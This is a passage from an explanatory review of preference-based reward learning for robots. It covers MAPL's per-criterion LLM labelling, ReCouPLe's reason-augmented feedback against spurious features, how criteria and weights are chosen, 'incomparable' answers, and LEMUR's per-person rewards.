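Narrower questions also seem to help when a machine labels the comparisons. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at a commanded speed on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. GPT-5 mini made all the comparisons. It was given numbers describing the robot's state at evenly spaced moments, and chose the better of two attempts on each of three criteria: following the commanded velocity, staying stable and moving smoothly.

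Chen and colleagues checked the answers on 100 pairs against a reward that experts had written by hand:

| Question | Overall | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one overall answer | 63% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three answers | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Three prompts, each asked several times | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

The first row measures agreement with the whole expert reward and the others with only one part of it, so the first is not directly comparable with the rest. The last two rows are a fairer comparison. Giving each criterion its own prompt considerably improved the answers about velocity, although some of the gain may come from asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer.

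A network with one output per criterion learns from these answers, and the program adds up the network's outputs with fixed weights. The robot's reward at each step is the change in this total. Using the total itself as the reward gave much worse results.

With 500 pairs of attempts, the resulting policies followed the commanded velocity as well as policies trained on the expert reward, and better on some terrains. A policy trained on velocity alone hardly learned to walk, and one trained on all three criteria scored nearly twice as high as the best policy trained on two.

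Unlike FPL, MAPL merges the criteria before they reach the policy, so changing their balance requires retraining. Chen and colleagues chose the weights by hand, although they describe their approach as free of task-specific reward engineering. They used 1.5 for velocity, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness on flat ground and hills, and raised smoothness to 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. Choosing these weights is still much less work than tuning the ten terms of the expert reward.

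### Giving a reason for the choice

An annotator can also make one overall choice and explain why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses these reasons to stop a reward model from learning the wrong feature. In the paper's example, a person always prefers the robot to pick up a large red box over a small blue one because the box has to hold toys. A model that rewards redness fits every choice but fails when the large box is blue.

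Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each attempt as a list of numbers φ. A language model that does not change during training turns the task description into a list θ and the reason into a list ψ. The reward is φ·θ, the sum of the products of matching entries. The program splits this reward into two parts:

reason part = (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / (ψ·ψ)

remainder = φ·θ − reason part

It then applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the reason part alone. The stricter of two versions also adds the squared difference between the two attempts' remainders to the loss, so that only the stated reason can explain the choice.

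In an example with lists of two numbers, ψ = (1, 0) stands for "the cube is larger" and θ = (0.8, 0.6) for the task. If the network represents the preferred attempt as (0, 2) and the other as (0, 0), their rewards are 1.2 and 0. An ordinary model would accept this representation because it predicts the right choice with a probability of 0.77. ReCouPLe treats the choice as unexplained because both reason parts are zero, and adds a penalty of 1.2² = 1.44. If the network instead represents the attempts as (2, 0) and (0, 0), the reason parts are 1.6 and 0, and there is no penalty.

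The network could still cheat by storing redness in the first number. The experiments discouraged this by using the same reason in several tasks. In simulation, the larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up and always blue when it had to place it in a bin, so redness couldn't stand for size in both. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and checked how often each reward model still preferred the attempt with the larger cube:

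| Training data | Picking up | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from that task only | 54% | 83% |
| Comparisons from both tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Both tasks, with a reason for every pair | 82% | 94% |
| Both tasks, with a reason for a quarter of pairs | 78% | 94% |

Collecting more comparisons helped much less than adding reasons. With 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 1,000, accuracy at picking up rose to 69 per cent without reasons and 91 per cent with them. With camera images as input, a model trained on the picking-up comparisons alone was right only 17 per cent of the time after the swap, so it had learned to judge by colour. Adding reasons raised accuracy to 71 per cent with two training tasks and 96 per cent with four.

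Reasons also helped on a task with no comparisons of its own, but only modestly. Accuracy rose from 55 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

A program generated all the choices and reasons in these experiments, and in the cube tasks the reason was always the true one. People may give reasons that are vague or only partly explain their choices. There is some evidence that people can give useful feedback in words. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes a user study in which a robot learned people's preferences more efficiently from remarks about how a movement should differ than from plain comparisons.

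ReCouPLe uses annotators' reasons to learn one reward that is less likely to depend on an accidental feature, but an annotator who prefers an attempt "because it is careful" doesn't indicate which attempt was faster. FPL records separate comparisons for care and speed, but its reward model could still score care by a background feature that happened to accompany it.

### Who decides what counts

Splitting "better" into criteria makes each question easier to answer, but somebody still has to choose the criteria and decide how to trade them off. The toast task is the only one in which annotators clearly wrote the criteria themselves. The researchers fixed the lists for the table and cube tasks in advance, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of the shorts task. The toast annotators used 41 different labels, while the policy's instruction contained five. Torne and colleagues allow either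 a person or a program to condense the labels, and condensing them can remove a concern that only one annotator raised.

The operator cannot ask for a criterion that the instruction leaves out. Torne and colleagues mention that a robot laying a table should avoid pointing a knife at anyone. Their example instruction for that task includes scores for the placement of the big plate, small plate, cup and cutlery and for the formality of the setting, but not for where the knife points.

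The operator also has to choose target scores, which the researchers list as a limitation. A standardised score measures an attempt against the others in the data. If every stored attempt was rough, a care score of 2 may still mean fairly rough handling, and the same score will mean something else after the next round of data collection. High targets can also conflict if the criteria aren't independent. A robot can move quickly and still choose the right peg, but it may not be able to set down a plate both very fast and very gently.

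With fixed weights, as in MAPL, the engineer sets the trade-off between criteria before training. In the earlier table-laying example, equal weights on speed and care give the fast attempt a total of 0.3 and the gentle one 0.5. Doubling the weight on speed changes the totals to 1.5 and −0.3, so the fast attempt now scores higher. Neither choice of weights fits the annotators' judgments better, because they judged the criteria separately and nobody asked them how much care they would give up to save a second. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead attaches a weighting to each comparison, so the same pair can have different winners under different weightings, and trains one policy that takes the weighting as an input.

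Annotators could also decline to make the trade-off. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adds "incomparable" to the usual answers of better, worse and equal. In its model, this answer becomes more likely as the difference between two attempts varies more from one criterion to another. For example, with two criteria and plausible values for the model's adjustable constants (0.5 for the tendency to answer "equal", 0 for the tendency to answer "incomparable" and 1 for sensitivity to conflict), an attempt that is 2 units better on both criteria wins 73 per cent of the time. An attempt that is 2 units better on speed but 2 units worse on safety is judged "incomparable" 82 per cent of the time.

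Earlier systems that discarded such pairs lost this evidence of a conflict. But Drago and colleagues prove that when there are two or more criteria, no model with these properties can have a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl. Training may therefore settle on a solution that isn't the best. Their model also doesn't account for people who answer "incomparable" because they couldn't tell what was happening in the videos.

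When people disagree with each other, a program can keep their rewards separate. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains one reward model per person, then a set of policies that balance those rewards differently, and each person picks a policy. In four simulated tasks with two scripted annotators who wanted conflicting things, a single reward trained on the pooled answers led to hardly any progress. The LEMUR policies came close to those trained on the annotators' true rewards. The scoring helped LEMUR because it used the best of six policies for each annotator, while a method that produced one compromise policy was scored on that policy alone.

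Adikari and colleagues also tested the method with human answers, which they gave themselves. One person wanted a simulated running robot to go fast, and the other wanted calm, low-effort movement. Each answered 200 questions in under half an hour. One of the resulting policies balanced the two styles. If the two people shared a physical robot, they would still have to agree on which policy it should run.
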